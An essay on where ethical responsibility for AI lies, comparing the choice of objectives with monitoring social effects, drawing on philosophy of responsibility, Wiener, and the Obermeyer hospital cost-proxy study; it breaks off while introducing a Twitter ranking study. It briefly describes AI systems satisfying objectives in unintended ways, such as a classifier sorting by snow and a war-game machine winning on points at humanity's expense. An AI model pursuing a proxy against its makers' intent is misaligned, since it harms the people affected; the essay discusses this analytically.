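# Where ethical responsibility for AI lies: the choice of goals or the effects on society

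## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now rank news, screen job applicants, set rents and write software. Much of the ethics of AI is a debate about who should keep such systems from doing harm, and at what point. The people who build a system decide what it is for and what to train it to pursue. Much of what follows is outside their control, because the system may learn something they did not expect, and once it is in use, customers, competitors and officials react to it in ways nobody specified in advance. One response is to focus ethical effort on the choice of objectives and the larger plans behind them, where the builders have the most control. Another is to watch the effects on social and economic life and correct them as they appear. The question is which approach deserves the emphasis, and whether the people who choose the objectives must also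 answer for the effects.

Who is answerable for an outcome is a separate question from where it is easiest to control, though people often confuse the two. A passer-by may be best placed to shut off a stranger's leaking tap without having caused the flood. Parents cannot control everything a child does, yet others expect them to apologise and help put things right when the child does damage, as the philosopher Trystan Goetze observes in *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* on the Blog of the APA.

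In this debate, "upstream" refers to decisions people make before a system's release, and "downstream" refers to whatever happens once the system is in use among people, firms and other systems. The developer builds and trains a system and the deployer puts it to use in a particular setting, though one company may do both. A problem is tractable if somebody can control it effectively with reasonable resources.

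### From a goal to its effects

Machine learning, the technique behind nearly all current AI, trains a program instead of having a programmer write out its steps, as in older kinds of software. Engineers supply data and a formula, called the objective function, that scores how well the program is doing. A training procedure then gradually adjusts the program's internal numbers to improve the score. In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, Hilbert (2026) points out that every branch of machine learning uses an objective function. People choose it when they label examples and set the penalty for a wrong answer, set the reward for a game-playing agent, or have a language model predict the next piece of text. Hilbert calls this choice the "founding intentional act" and separates the goal, which the function encodes, from the intention, which is the human act of choosing the goal and standing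 behind it.

Four links, in order, connect that intention to what happens in the world. The intended goal is what people want from the system. The specified objective is what they train or instruct the system to pursue, in a form that a machine can use. The learned behaviour, which training produces, is what the system does across the situations it meets. The effect on society is what changes among people and institutions because the system is in use.

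Things can go wrong between any two links. Engineers often cannot measure what they want, so they use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. Hilbert's example is an American health-risk program whose designers optimised for past medical costs when what mattered was medical need. A system can also meet its objective in the wrong way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) describes a program that learns to tell wolves from huskies. If every wolf in the training photographs stands in snow and every husky in a town, the program may sort by snow. Its training score would not reveal the problem, but it would then mistake a wolf on a city street for a husky.

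The agenda is the larger purpose above the chain. Each AI system has its own objective, but the agenda determines which systems get research, money and engineers, and therefore which ones exist.

When a business pays for a program that ranks the posts in a social media feed, the business sets the agenda. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, social media companies aim chiefly to gain, hold and direct attention, which also keeps up their supply of data. A public library with the same engineers might build a different feed, or none. Suppose the intended goal of the team building the program is to show each reader posts that are worth the reader's time. Worth is hard to measure and clicks are easy to count, so the team uses clicks instead. The program estimates the probability that the reader will click on each post and ranks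 the posts from highest to lowest, so a post at 10 per cent goes above one at 4 per cent. The team has specified a training penalty for wrong estimates and a rule for sorting posts by those estimates, and neither includes a measure of whether a post is worth the reader's time.

The learned behaviour is more specific than either. Perhaps the program comes to favour headlines that leave out the key fact, because readers click to find it out, though no engineer wrote a rule about headlines. The effects are that writers notice which posts spread and change how they write, a newspaper retrains its editors, a small choir finds an audience it could never have paid to reach, and some readers stay up later than they meant to. The new posts and clicks become data for the next round of training, so the last link feeds back into the third.

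People make choices all along the chain, not only at the top. Hilbert divides it into five layers according to who decides: the objective, the training, the deployment, the user's own requests, and the duty of care after release. In the feed, somebody selects the training data, somebody decides whether twelve-year-olds may open an account, readers decide what to click, and somebody decides whether to read the complaints.

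### Four meanings of "indeterministic"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* (2003) roughly defines determinism as the idea that earlier events and conditions, together with the laws of nature, necessitate every event. People who say that the effects of AI contain an indeterministic element are usually talking about something more ordinary, such as chance in the system's outputs, behaviour that depends on training and context, people and firms adapting to the system, or ignorance of what the effects will be. They are rarely disputing determinism in the sense defined here.

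Chance in outputs is the most literal of these. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, computes a probability for each possible next piece of text and then draws one at random, so the same question can bring different answers. Engineers can make the model always take the likeliest piece instead, but in practice the answers still vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why. Computers round long numbers, so the order of an addition can change the sum. For example, a computer can evaluate (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0 but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. The order of the additions inside a model depends on how many requests the server processes together, and so on how many other people are using it. The server would return the same answers every time if it received exactly the same set of requests, but the results look random to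 a single user, who cannot see the other requests.

In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026), the philosopher Christian List makes the general point that the same system can be deterministic at one level of description and indeterministic at another, because the coarser description leaves out the details that fix the outcome. Whether an AI is deterministic therefore depends on the level of description. For ethical purposes, chance in outputs is probably the least troublesome of the four. Engineers put most of it there on purpose, and Thinking Machines describes how to remove the rest. Hilbert compares a language model to a die with astronomically many sides. The die's maker chose the odds but not the roll, and Hilbert holds the maker responsible for the odds.

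An AI system's behavior can depend on its training and context without being random. The wolf program could run on a machine that always gives the same output for the same input and still surprise its makers, because what it learned depended on the photographs as well as the objective. Context adds to the difficulty because nobody can test more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Hilbert estimates that about 10 to the power of 640,000 different inputs could fill a single prompt to the language model GPT-4.

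When people and firms adapt, the uncertainty lies outside the machine. A team could set every number in its ranking program without determining how writers and advertisers will respond. But a free choice can still be predictable. List, who dislikes alcohol, orders a soft drink at every restaurant. Friends can predict the order, but List is still choosing it. Advertisers who chase easy attention may be just as predictable.

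The remaining case is ignorance, where someone could have discovered the outcome in advance but nobody looked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells an example from the computer ethicist Don Gotterbarn. A programmer had to write code to raise and lower an X-ray device on a pole to whatever height a technician set, and did so without considering who might be underneath. A technician later lowered the device to table height with a patient still there, and it crushed the patient, even though the code worked exactly as written. Calling such an outcome indeterministic would excuse it merely through word choice. The relevant test is whether it was foreseeable, meaning that someone taking reasonable care could have anticipated it, at least in kind, whether or not anyone did.

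A system can be deterministic without being predictable, or predictable without being deterministic. For example, one rule doubles a number between 0 and 1, drops any whole part, and repeats. The rule involves no chance, but an error of one millionth in the starting number doubles at each step. After twenty steps the error is as large as the whole range, so the forecast is useless. Mathematicians call this sensitive dependence, and it is a defining feature of chaotic systems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on chaos notes that these systems are deterministic. A later version of the encyclopedia's *Causal Determinism* adds that there may be no reasonable finite agent who could predict even a small, well-defined part of the world for a limited time.

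A fair die is the reverse case. Nobody can predict the next roll, but in 6,000 rolls the number of sixes will almost certainly fall between 900 and 1,100. Large AI services have similar regularities. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has estimated that 0.07 per cent of the people who use it in a given week show signs of psychosis or mania. Hilbert calculates that this amounts to 630,000 people, based on 900 million weekly users. The company can plan for roughly that many people even though it cannot predict who they will be.

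However, averages are a guide only while the odds stay the same. The comparison with a die fails here because writers, readers and advertisers change in response to a feed, whereas a die is unaffected by people betting on it. Last year's average may therefore be a poor guide to next year's.

### Senses and conditions of responsibility

The word "responsible", like "indeterministic", is ambiguous. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four senses, following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. The least demanding is causal responsibility, which means that someone or something was a cause of the outcome, as a storm can be of a shipwreck. The test is whether it was a necessary element of some set of conditions that together sufficed to produce the outcome. If a false rumour spreads through the feed, the click objective may pass this test, and so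 may the author of the post and the readers who shared it.

Forward-looking responsibility is a duty "to see to it that something is the case", a phrase that *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) adopts. Porter and colleagues treat it as attaching mainly to roles, and add that a role can be bad. A role's duties should be clear, suited to the setting, achievable with the support available, and compatible with the person's other duties. For example, no safety driver can fulfil a duty to take over a self-driving car instantly.

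Backward-looking responsibility concerns what has already happened, and it has a weaker and a stronger form. In the weaker form, an outcome was someone's doing, so others may fairly ask for that person's reasons. In the stronger form, the person also fell short of a duty or a general standard of care, and deserves blame. The remaining sense, legal liability, is exposure to punishment or to an order to pay compensation under legal rules. It often depends on fault. In negligence, for example, a claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm the duty covers. But under strict liability, a manufacturer can be liable without having done anything blameworthy.

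The senses partly depend on one another. Porter and colleagues hold that a person must be a cause of an outcome to be liable or morally responsible for it, but that being a cause is not enough for either. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023), however, allows for forms of moral responsibility that rest on social norms and do not always involve causation. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* ties blame to duty instead, holding that what a person had a duty to secure determines what that person must later answer for. If that is right, ease of control can affect answerability, but only indirectly, by giving a reason to assign the duty to one person rather than another.

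Most philosophers hold that present-day machines cannot be morally responsible. Porter and colleagues exclude them because an AI system cannot choose not to act as it does. List thinks that some AI systems may have free will, but that free will is not enough for moral responsibility without a capacity for moral thought. On the prevailing view, both individual people and institutions such as companies can be morally responsible.

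Most accounts of moral responsibility set at least three conditions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on computing. The person must have had some causal influence on the outcome, been able to know what might follow, and been free to act otherwise. Computing makes causal influence harder to trace because many people, and sometimes years, separate a decision from its result. It makes consequences harder to foresee because the workings of a complex system are hard to understand, for the judge or clerk who relies on its output and often for its makers too. Automation limits freedom when it removes the discretion of the people who carry out a decision, such as a benefits officer who can no longer depart from what the software prescribes. Some philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where no person meets the conditions.

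The conditions also affect one another, at least in how people experience them. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which people oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt they had known less and done less to cause the crash than those with one. This is evidence about feelings of responsibility, which may differ from responsibility itself.

A person who fails the conditions for responsibility at the moment of harm can still be responsible because of an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash but could have refused the drinks. The same reasoning applies to early choices in AI. Suppose an executive chose clicks as the objective for the feed, under no pressure and with other options available. The executive was free, and the choice helped cause what followed. The remaining condition is knowledge, which depends on whether a careful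 person in the same position at the time could have foreseen effects of that kind.

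## The arguments for each emphasis, premise by premise

An executive who chooses clicks as the objective for a news feed controls that choice, but has much less control over what writers, readers and advertisers do once the feed is running. This difference is the starting point for the view that ethical effort belongs upstream. Set out in full, the argument has five steps:

1. People are responsible for outcomes to the extent that they can control them and know about them.
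2. The people who set objectives and agendas control that choice and know what they chose.
3. Nobody can reliably predict or steer the effects that a system's indeterministic elements have in society.
4. Ethical control is therefore most tractable at the choice of goals.
5. Responsibility therefore lies chiefly with the people who make that choice.

Step 4 is about where control is easiest and step 5 is about who is answerable, so the argument needs a reason for moving from one to the other.

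### Why start with goals

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener thought it quite possible that learning machines would one day decide when to fire missiles. Training such a machine on real wars would probably wipe out humanity before it had learned enough, so it would have to learn from war games, and somebody would have to write the rules for scoring a victory. If those rules did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points while sacrificing everything people cared about, including the nation's survival. It would have done exactly what its makers trained it to do, and they could only have fixed the mistake before the war, by correcting the scoring rules.

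Wiener advised people to make certain, before they start a machine, that its purpose is the one "which we really desire". His advice was for machines that act so fast and irrevocably that people cannot gather the information to intervene before the action is complete. It therefore applies fully to missiles but less to a news feed, because engineers can change a ranking rule after seeing bad results.

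Another reason to start with goals comes from the philosophy of action. Popa argues in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that nobody can fully describe what an AI system is doing without mentioning what people want from it. Popa defines an agent minimally, as something distinct from its surroundings that acts by itself and according to some goal or norm. An animal's goals, such as survival and reproduction, come from evolution, while an AI system's goals come from the people who design it, and any smaller goals it sets for itself serve theirs.

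Popa's main example is a program that monitors a person's mental health and suggests where to find help. When the signs are ambiguous, it overestimates the risk of self-harm. This makes sense if the designers wanted to encourage people to seek help, but someone who looked only at the program's calculations might take it for an error. Popa adds that often nobody can follow the individual operations inside a machine-learning system, but people can understand its goals, if the designers disclose them, and can check whether its behaviour matches.

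In *The Artificial Intelligence of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2020) argues that people are responsible for AI by default because it is artificial, meaning that people made it. Bryson thinks this includes machine learning, because people still choose the learning method and the data, and decide how to test the system and when it is good enough to release. Developers can record all these decisions. Auditors examine companies without asking how employees' brain cells work, and Bryson thinks a court or regulator can likewise judge developers by their procedures without understanding every calculation in the software.

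In *Reframing AI Discourse*, Johnson and Verdicchio (2017) make a similar argument against the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who introduced the term "responsibility gap". Matthias imagined a robot dog that learns to save its battery by galloping, then runs into a small child and injures them. He considered this unforeseeable and held that nobody could justly be blamed. Johnson and Verdicchio reply that the designers gave the robot the goal of saving power and the ability to gallop, and should also have given it the goal of avoiding obstacles. Even if one machine designed another, they argue, the goal would always trace back to some person's choice. They use the term "sociotechnical blindness" for the habit of overlooking the people who make such choices.

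### Whether the choosers know what they chose

These arguments establish that somebody chose the goal. The upstream argument also requires that the choosers knew what they were choosing, which is less certain. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) describes human goals as often amorphous, or easy to grasp intuitively but hard to express. People weigh their many goals against one another without noticing, but a machine that pursues only one goal will not. In the paper's example, a developer builds a recommendation program to maximise engagement on a social network and gets unexpected side effects because the goal was too narrow.

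The executive who chose clicks is in the same position. The executive knows that the feed will favour posts that people click on, but may not know that this will reward headlines that leave out the key fact. Someone can know what an objective measures without knowing what it will encourage, and training can also produce behaviour that departs from the objective altogether.

*Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) gives a further reason for doubt. People disagree about what is ethically best, so nobody should expect those who specify a system's rewards to get them right, "especially not in one go". If so, choosing goals well involves changing them later in light of what the system has been doing, which means that upstream control requires some knowledge from downstream. The paper also points out that the people who specify the rewards may not be responsible for the decision to deploy the system.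 An engineer who writes a reward on a manager's orders may have had no say in the agenda.

### How unpredictable the effects need to be

Recent work gives some support to the premise that the effects are unpredictable, but does not establish it. *Socio-technical aspects of Agentic AI* (2026), which concerns systems that carry out tasks with little or no human intervention, observes that autonomy makes responsibility harder to assign once such systems operate beyond direct human control. But responsibility may be hard to assign even for an effect that everyone foresaw.

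Bryson is more optimistic about prediction. Testers can vary the inputs to a system they do not understand and record how the outputs change. If the outputs involve chance, statistics can still give the probability of each result, and courts already deal with such probabilities in medical cases. Johnson and Verdicchio add that a machine's abilities limit what it can do. The owner of a robot vacuum cleaner cannot predict its path across the floor but can be confident that it will not climb the wall. When a Microsoft chatbot learned racial slurs from people on Twitter, nobody had predicted the content of its posts, but it did not gain new abilities, such as using internet banking.

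That limit is less reassuring for newer systems. A program that can write and run its own code on a computer with internet access also has a fixed set of abilities, but its makers can predict little from a list of those abilities because they allow so many different actions.

Defenders of the upstream argument also have a reason not to exaggerate the uncertainty. If nobody could predict anything about an objective's effects, nobody would have grounds for preferring one objective to another, and choosing carefully would protect no one. The missile example works only because a bad scoring rule makes disaster more likely. The argument therefore needs the moderate premise that goals make some kinds of effect more likely, though the details are hard to foresee. But people who can foresee a kind of effect meet part of the knowledge condition for being responsible for it.

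### Control, blame and luck

The first premise ties responsibility to control and knowledge. The part about control resembles what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) calls the Control Principle: people can be morally assessed for something only to the extent that it depends on factors under their control. It follows that two people who differ only in matters beyond their control deserve the same assessment. The principle fits many everyday judgements. For example, people usually stop blaming a stranger for stepping on their toes when they learn that somebody pushed her.

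Other judgements conflict with it. Thomas Nagel's *Moral Luck* (1979) describes a truck driver who has neglected to have the brakes checked. If no emergency arises, the driver has little to feel guilty about. If a child runs into the road and the bad brakes contribute to the child's death, the driver will feel to blame, and other people will agree. Yet the driver is equally negligent in both cases and has no control over whether a child runs into the road. Nagel calls it moral luck when people still judge someone for something that depends significantly on factors beyond that person's control.

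The same problem arises for people who choose objectives. Suppose two executives at different companies choose clicks as the objective for their feeds, on the same evidence and with equal care. In one city, a false rumour spreads through the feed and a crowd burns down a shop. In the other city, the rumour never starts. According to the Control Principle, the executives are equally to blame, but the shopkeeper may find that hard to accept. The encyclopedia describes a compromise that some philosophers favour, in which the first executive is responsible for more things, including the fire, but is no more to blame than the second.

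In *Responsibility Internalism & Responsibility for AI* (2023), the philosopher Huzeyfe Demirtas rejects even that compromise, arguing that whether people deserve praise or blame depends only on factors internal to them, such as what they believed and how freely they acted. On this view, people are never to blame for the consequences of their actions, and those consequences never increase their blame.

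Demirtas supports this by asking which consequences could count. Suppose somebody turns on a light without knowing that the switch also starts a torture machine in the next room. If all consequences counted, this person would be to blame for torture, which is absurd. If only consequences the person expected, or should have expected, count, then blame seems to depend entirely on the expectation, which the person had whether or not the consequence followed. One could also require that the consequence actually occur, but Demirtas sees no reason why that should make a difference.

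A defender of moral luck could answer that blame can depend on both fault and outcome, just as a bet pays out only if somebody placed it and the horse won. This comparison shows that outcomes could count towards blame, but not why they should. Nagel says that people judge negligence roughly as if they multiplied the degree of fault by the seriousness of the outcome. A driver with no fault therefore gets no blame, however terrible the accident, while a small fault can bring heavy blame if a child dies. Nagel does not claim that this pattern is rational, and he thinks philosophers have no satisfactory solution to the problem.

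The internalist view supports the upstream argument less than it appears to. It bases blame only on choices, not effects, but people make choices at every stage. A hospital manager who installs the mental health program without reading its instructions has made a choice too, and internalism gives no reason to judge it more lightly than the designer's. Demirtas also concludes that nobody is ever responsible, in the sense of deserving blame, for what an AI system does. The designers could then be to blame for choosing carelessly, but an upstream argument that relies on internalism cannot show that they are to blame for the harm that followed.

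If dependence on luck rules out responsibility for effects, as a strict Control Principle implies, it threatens to rule out responsibility for the choice of objective too. Nagel points out that luck affects choices as well as results, since people do not choose their circumstances or most of their character. The executive works for a company that depends on advertising revenue, and might have made a better choice when running a public library's feed. The defender can avoid this problem by requiring reasonable rather than complete control. But then people can also be responsible for effects they partly control, and the contrast between goals and effects is a matter of degree.

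### The downstream argument

The case for attending to effects also begins with an ordinary thought. A click objective in a program that nobody runs harms nobody. The argument has four steps:

1. What matters morally about an AI system is its effects on people.
2. The same objective has different effects in different settings.
3. The people in a setting can see the effects there and act on them.
4. Responsibility therefore lies largely with those people.

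These people include the deployer, professionals who use the system in their work, and officials who supervise it. They may also include members of the public who have a real choice about how to use it.

An objection to the opening premise is that some choices are wrong whatever comes of them. A person who builds a program to cheat pensioners has done wrong even if it never works. Immanuel Kant held that a good will keeps its full worth even if it achieves nothing. A defender of the downstream view can accept both points by distinguishing, as the encyclopedia does, between judging whether a state of affairs is good or bad and judging whether a person deserves praise or blame. AI may be worth worrying about because of its effects even if those effects have no bearing on blame. But the premise is then no longer about who is responsible, so the rest of the argument must establish that.

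The premise about settings is easier to defend. Popa's mental health program could serve one patient who sees a therapist every week and another who has no other help. If it classifies both as recovered too soon, the therapist may notice the mistake in time to help the first patient, while the second relapses alone. The software and its objective are the same in both cases. Popa therefore holds the designers and programmers responsible, and possibly also the medical professionals who judged the program suitable for the patient and the institutions that approved it.

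Other writers who stress that AI is a human product also look beyond the designers. Johnson and Verdicchio define an AI system as the software together with the people and arrangements that make it useful, so those who launch, monitor and maintain it are part of the system. *Relational Artificial Intelligence* (2022) holds people and organisations responsible both for deciding to use AI in a particular context and for what the application does there. Bryson argues that whoever chooses to let an AI system operate autonomously should pay the fine or go to jail if it breaks the law. These arguments are reasons not to blame the machine, but they do not show that responsibility lies with designers rather than deployers.

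The premise that people on the spot can see and act is the weakest of the three. They do know things that designers don't. A nurse, for example, may notice that a patient has stopped eating. But some effects are visible only across many users. Suppose the program wrongly tells one user in every thousand that all is well. A clinician with 50 patients who use it has about a 5 per cent chance of having at least one such case. A company with a million users has about a thousand cases and could find the pattern if it looked. The developer is therefore better placed to observe this kind of effect, even though the harm occurs far downstream.

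Wiener gives reasons to doubt that people will act in time to avert a disaster. They need information as well as an off switch. Wiener compares people who lack that information to a patient whose muscles work but who cannot stand because the patient has lost the sense of where the limbs are. In another example, an owner programs a bottle factory for maximum production and goes bankrupt because the unsold bottles reveal the problem six months too late. A related difficulty, Collingridge's dilemma, is that a technology is often hard to change by the time its effects are clear.

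The same article contains some of the best support for watching machines after they start. Wiener rejected the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. Draughts programs of the time reviewed past games to adjust the weight they gave to each feature of a position. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, they could beat their programmers with tactics the programmers had not foreseen. If a machine can find strategies its makers never thought of, they cannot settle everything by choosing its purpose well.

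Wiener's remedy was that human understanding of machines should keep pace with their performance, which means continuing to study them in use. In a later book, Wiener also called unemployment from automation a vital difficulty that had already arrived. People who cite Wiener only for the warning about purposes leave out this concern with effects.

### From ease of control to responsibility

Both arguments end by identifying people who are well placed to exercise control and concluding that responsibility lies chiefly or largely with them. The inference is doubtful in both, but the problem is clearer in the upstream version because it depends heavily on what is easiest.

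Ease of control is a poor guide to importance. A hospital has complete control over the typeface on its consent forms and only partial control over infections on its wards, but it would be strange for the typeface to get most of its ethical attention. Importance depends on how much good the available control can do, so a small influence over a grave harm may matter more than full control over a trivial one. Goals may well be important, but showing this requires separate evidence of how much they affect outcomes.

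How controllable an effect is also depends on what people have done about it. Nagel's driver could not have stopped the truck in time with its brakes in that state, but this does not excuse the driver, who had a duty to maintain them. A company that releases software without a way to record errors will likewise find the effects hard to control. If this difficulty reduced responsibility regardless of its cause, the company could escape blame by failing to record errors. Bryson, for whom responsibility is "not a fact of nature", would treat a failure to provide for accountability as a form of negligence.

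The word "responsible" also changes meaning during the upstream argument. The opening premise uses it in the backward-looking sense of answering for outcomes. The tractability step is at most a reason to give somebody a forward-looking duty. Suppose the executive who chose clicks as the objective has retired. The successor is now best placed to change the objective and has a duty to consider doing so, but is not to blame for the original choice. The retired executive may still be to blame, though he or she can no longer change anything.

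Demirtas's examples show another difference between duty and blame: people can owe something without having done anything blameworthy. Someone who takes another person's property by honest mistake must give it back, and the owner of a farm animal that escapes through nobody's fault may have to pay for the damage. A company could therefore owe compensation or repairs for effects it could not have controlled, even if internalism is correct and those effects add nothing to its blame.

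The word "chiefly" is also a problem because it suggests that people divide a fixed amount of responsibility among themselves. If two lifeguards ignore a drowning swimmer whom either could have saved, each is fully to blame. Likewise, a designer's serious fault does not make a deployer's fault smaller.

The upstream side's best reply is to stop inferring blame from ease of control and argue only about duties. A duty is reasonable only if its holder can carry it out, so it makes sense to assign duties first to the people with the most control. Those who choose a system's goals usually have a say in whether anyone will be able to control its effects. They can require the software to log its advice, let clinicians overrule it, and pay somebody to read the complaints. The duty to make effects more controllable therefore falls largely on them, because a hospital, for example, can consult a log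 only if the developer has built one.

This argument is better than the original. It gives developers demanding duties before release by counting logs, overrides and complaint handling as part of the choice of goals, even though these exist to let people respond to effects. The deployer still has duties too. If the developer supplies a clear log and the hospital never opens it, the hospital has failed the patient whose decline the log recorded, even though the developer had more control at the start.

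## How the choice of an objective shapes outcomes

Giving developers the first duty to choose goals well makes sense only if reasonable objectives can lead to substantially different results, and if people can tell which results came from the objective. Researchers can test this by changing what a system optimises, or how it ranks things, and keeping everything else the same. In one hospital program, a new objective nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients in the group rated as highest risk. On social media, new ranking rules clearly change what people see, but their measured effects on what people think range from small to none.

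### From a wish to a number

Engineers usually train a program to make predictions by using past examples paired with the right answer, called the label. When their records do not include what they want to predict, they have to choose a proxy as the label. Data scientists call this step problem formulation. It is partly technical, because some records are more complete than others, but it also involves judging what matters and how much.

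Many systems combine several proxies, so someone has to decide how much each one counts. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that in April 2023, Twitter's ranking program predicted ten kinds of engagement with each post, including replying to it and staying on it for at least two minutes.

Suppose the team behind the news feed ranks posts using only two predictions: the chance that a reader will comment on a post, and the chance that the reader will say, on reflection, that it was worth reading. For post A, which mocks a local politician, the chances are 0.10 and 0.20. For post B, which explains a change to the bus timetable, they are 0.04 and 0.60. The program multiplies each chance by a weight and adds the results. If the comment weight is 1 and the reflection weight is *w*, post A scores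 0.10 + 0.20*w* and post B scores 0.04 + 0.60*w*. Post B ranks first when *w* exceeds 0.15.

| Reflection weight | Score of post A | Score of post B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.04 | A |
| 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 | A |
| 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.13 | Tie |
| 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.16 | B |

The reflection weight sets how much readers' considered approval counts relative to comments. For every 1,000 readers, showing post A instead of post B brings 60 more comments, but 400 fewer people find the post worth reading. A team that sets the weight at 0.10 has decided, perhaps without noticing, that one comment is worth as much as the considered approval of ten readers. The team cannot determine whether that weight is right by improving its predictions.

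The ranking also depends on the predictions. If post B's true chance of approval on reflection were 0.30, it would rank first only if the reflection weight exceeded 0.60. A feed's operators can count every comment, but they have to ask readers what they think on reflection, and Milli and colleagues note that platforms rarely have such answers. A team may therefore give comments more weight because it has better data on them.

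Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard choices in artificial intelligence*, distinguish two reasons a team may not know what to specify. Under normative uncertainty, a standard exists but the system has yet to learn it. If readers broadly agree on what makes a post worthwhile, the team could discover that standard with a large enough survey. Under normative indeterminacy, the people affected share no standard. Readers, advertisers and the politician in post A may disagree about how much lively argument is worth, and more data would only describe their disagreement. Dobbe and colleagues conclude that mathematics alone cannot settle such cases, and that developers need ways for the people affected to help set the criteria.

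### The operator's goals and society's

The right weight also depends on whose goals the feed should serve. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit call a system directly aligned if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, meaning whoever creates, runs and controls it. They call it socially aligned if its goals are consistent with those of society, counting the welfare of everybody it affects. The two differ because of externalities, which are effects on people who have not agreed to them and are not compensated. If post A leaves a reader angry enough to shout at a neighbour who has never used the site, the neighbour suffers an externality.

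Their example of Mark, a developer whose engagement program increases political polarisation as a side effect, has two versions. In one, he is dismayed to learn of the polarisation, which makes this a failure of direct alignment. In the other, he finds out and carries on. The program is then doing what he wants, so the failure is one of social alignment.

The software and its effects could be the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. The dismayed Mark needs a better objective, which good engineers may be able to supply. The indifferent Mark already has the objective he wants, so someone else must give him a reason to change it, for example through law, social pressure or the loss of customers. Urging developers to think harder about goals helps only if they care about the effects.

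For Korinek and Balwit, social alignment requires the balance of benefits and harms that society would choose, which can include some externalities. A company that improves its product takes customers from a rival, for example, and most societies accept the rival's loss. But society may have no consistent choice. Suppose three councillors are choosing whether a public library's feed should rank posts by clicks, date or readers' considered approval. One prefers clicks to date and date to approval. Another prefers date to approval and approval to clicks. The last prefers approval to clicks and clicks to date. By two votes to one, the council prefers clicks to date, date to approval, and approval to clicks, so its preferences form a cycle.

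The French mathematician Condorcet described this problem in 1785. The economist Kenneth Arrow later showed that it is not limited to majority voting. No method of combining individual rankings can guarantee a consistent group ranking and also meet a few modest conditions, unless one person dictates the result. Korinek and Balwit therefore settle for a partial ranking based on judgements that nearly everybody shares, such as that it is good to save lives and wrong to discriminate actively against minorities. A system is socially misaligned if it goes against those judgements. Any objective will be contentious on matters where people disagree.

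### A hospital program that predicted costs

Racial bias in medical care is not contentious, so it is a clearer test of what an objective can do than the weight given to comments, which probably is. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, investigated a program of the kind Hilbert describes, which predicted medical costs although medical need was what mattered. The case is now several years old, but the investigators had the program's inputs, objective and scores, as well as the patients' later health records, which outsiders seldom get.

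American health systems used the program to find patients with complex illnesses who would benefit from extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The study covered 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Patients who scored in the top 3 per cent were automatically identified for the extra help. The hospital asked doctors to consider it for patients above the 55th percentile.

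The program did not use race, and it was good at its specified objective, predicting each patient's medical costs in the coming year. At the median score, actual costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. Anyone who checked only these predictions would have found little wrong, but at the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

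The gap arose because Black patients received less care than white patients who were equally ill. For the same number of chronic illnesses, their care cost about $1,801 less a year. Obermeyer and colleagues point to distrust, discrimination, and barriers that come with poverty, such as poor transport and jobs that leave no time for appointments. A program that predicts costs accurately will treat people who get less care as though they needed less.

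To isolate the effect of the objective, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new programs on the same data and in the same way, changing only what each one predicted. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the program predicted total cost, 21.0 per cent when it predicted avoidable cost from emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7 per cent when it predicted the number of chronic illnesses that flared up during the year. Predicting illnesses instead of total cost would have left the hospital somewhat less able to anticipate its bills, since the highest-risk group would have accounted for 12.1 per cent of all costs rather than 16.5 per cent.

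The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic illnesses in total than white patients. The researchers then suggested a label that combined health with cost. Changing only the label cut the excess to 7,758, a fall of 84 per cent.

This is strong evidence that an objective can have large and traceable effects. The experiment changed only the objective, and for the highest-scoring patients the program's score led almost directly to the hospital's decision. Doctors had a say over patients with lower scores, but they corrected very little. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who joined the scheme, compared with 18.3 per cent in a simulation that picked randomly among patients with similar scores, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst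 predicted health would have raised the figure to 29.2 per cent. People who use a program's scores may fail to make up for a bad objective even when they have the authority to do so.

The case does not show that the right objective was obvious. Predicting cost was standard practice among companies, public agencies and non-profit hospitals, and the scheme was partly meant to save money. But researchers had known for at least two decades that American medicine spent less on Black patients than on other patients with the same needs. Anyone taking reasonable care could therefore have foreseen the bias, even if nobody intended or noticed it.

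The investigators found the problem by comparing scores with the health of real patients, and nobody changed the label until then. The new label is still an imperfect measure of need, because a person who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. The experiments measured who would be selected for help, but not whether those patients became healthier.

### What an engagement objective selects

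A social media feed affects people less directly, because a program selects the posts but readers interpret them. Milli and colleagues studied both the selection and the readers' responses on Twitter in February 2023. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten posts that Twitter's engagement-based program would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about every post, with the two sets mixed together.

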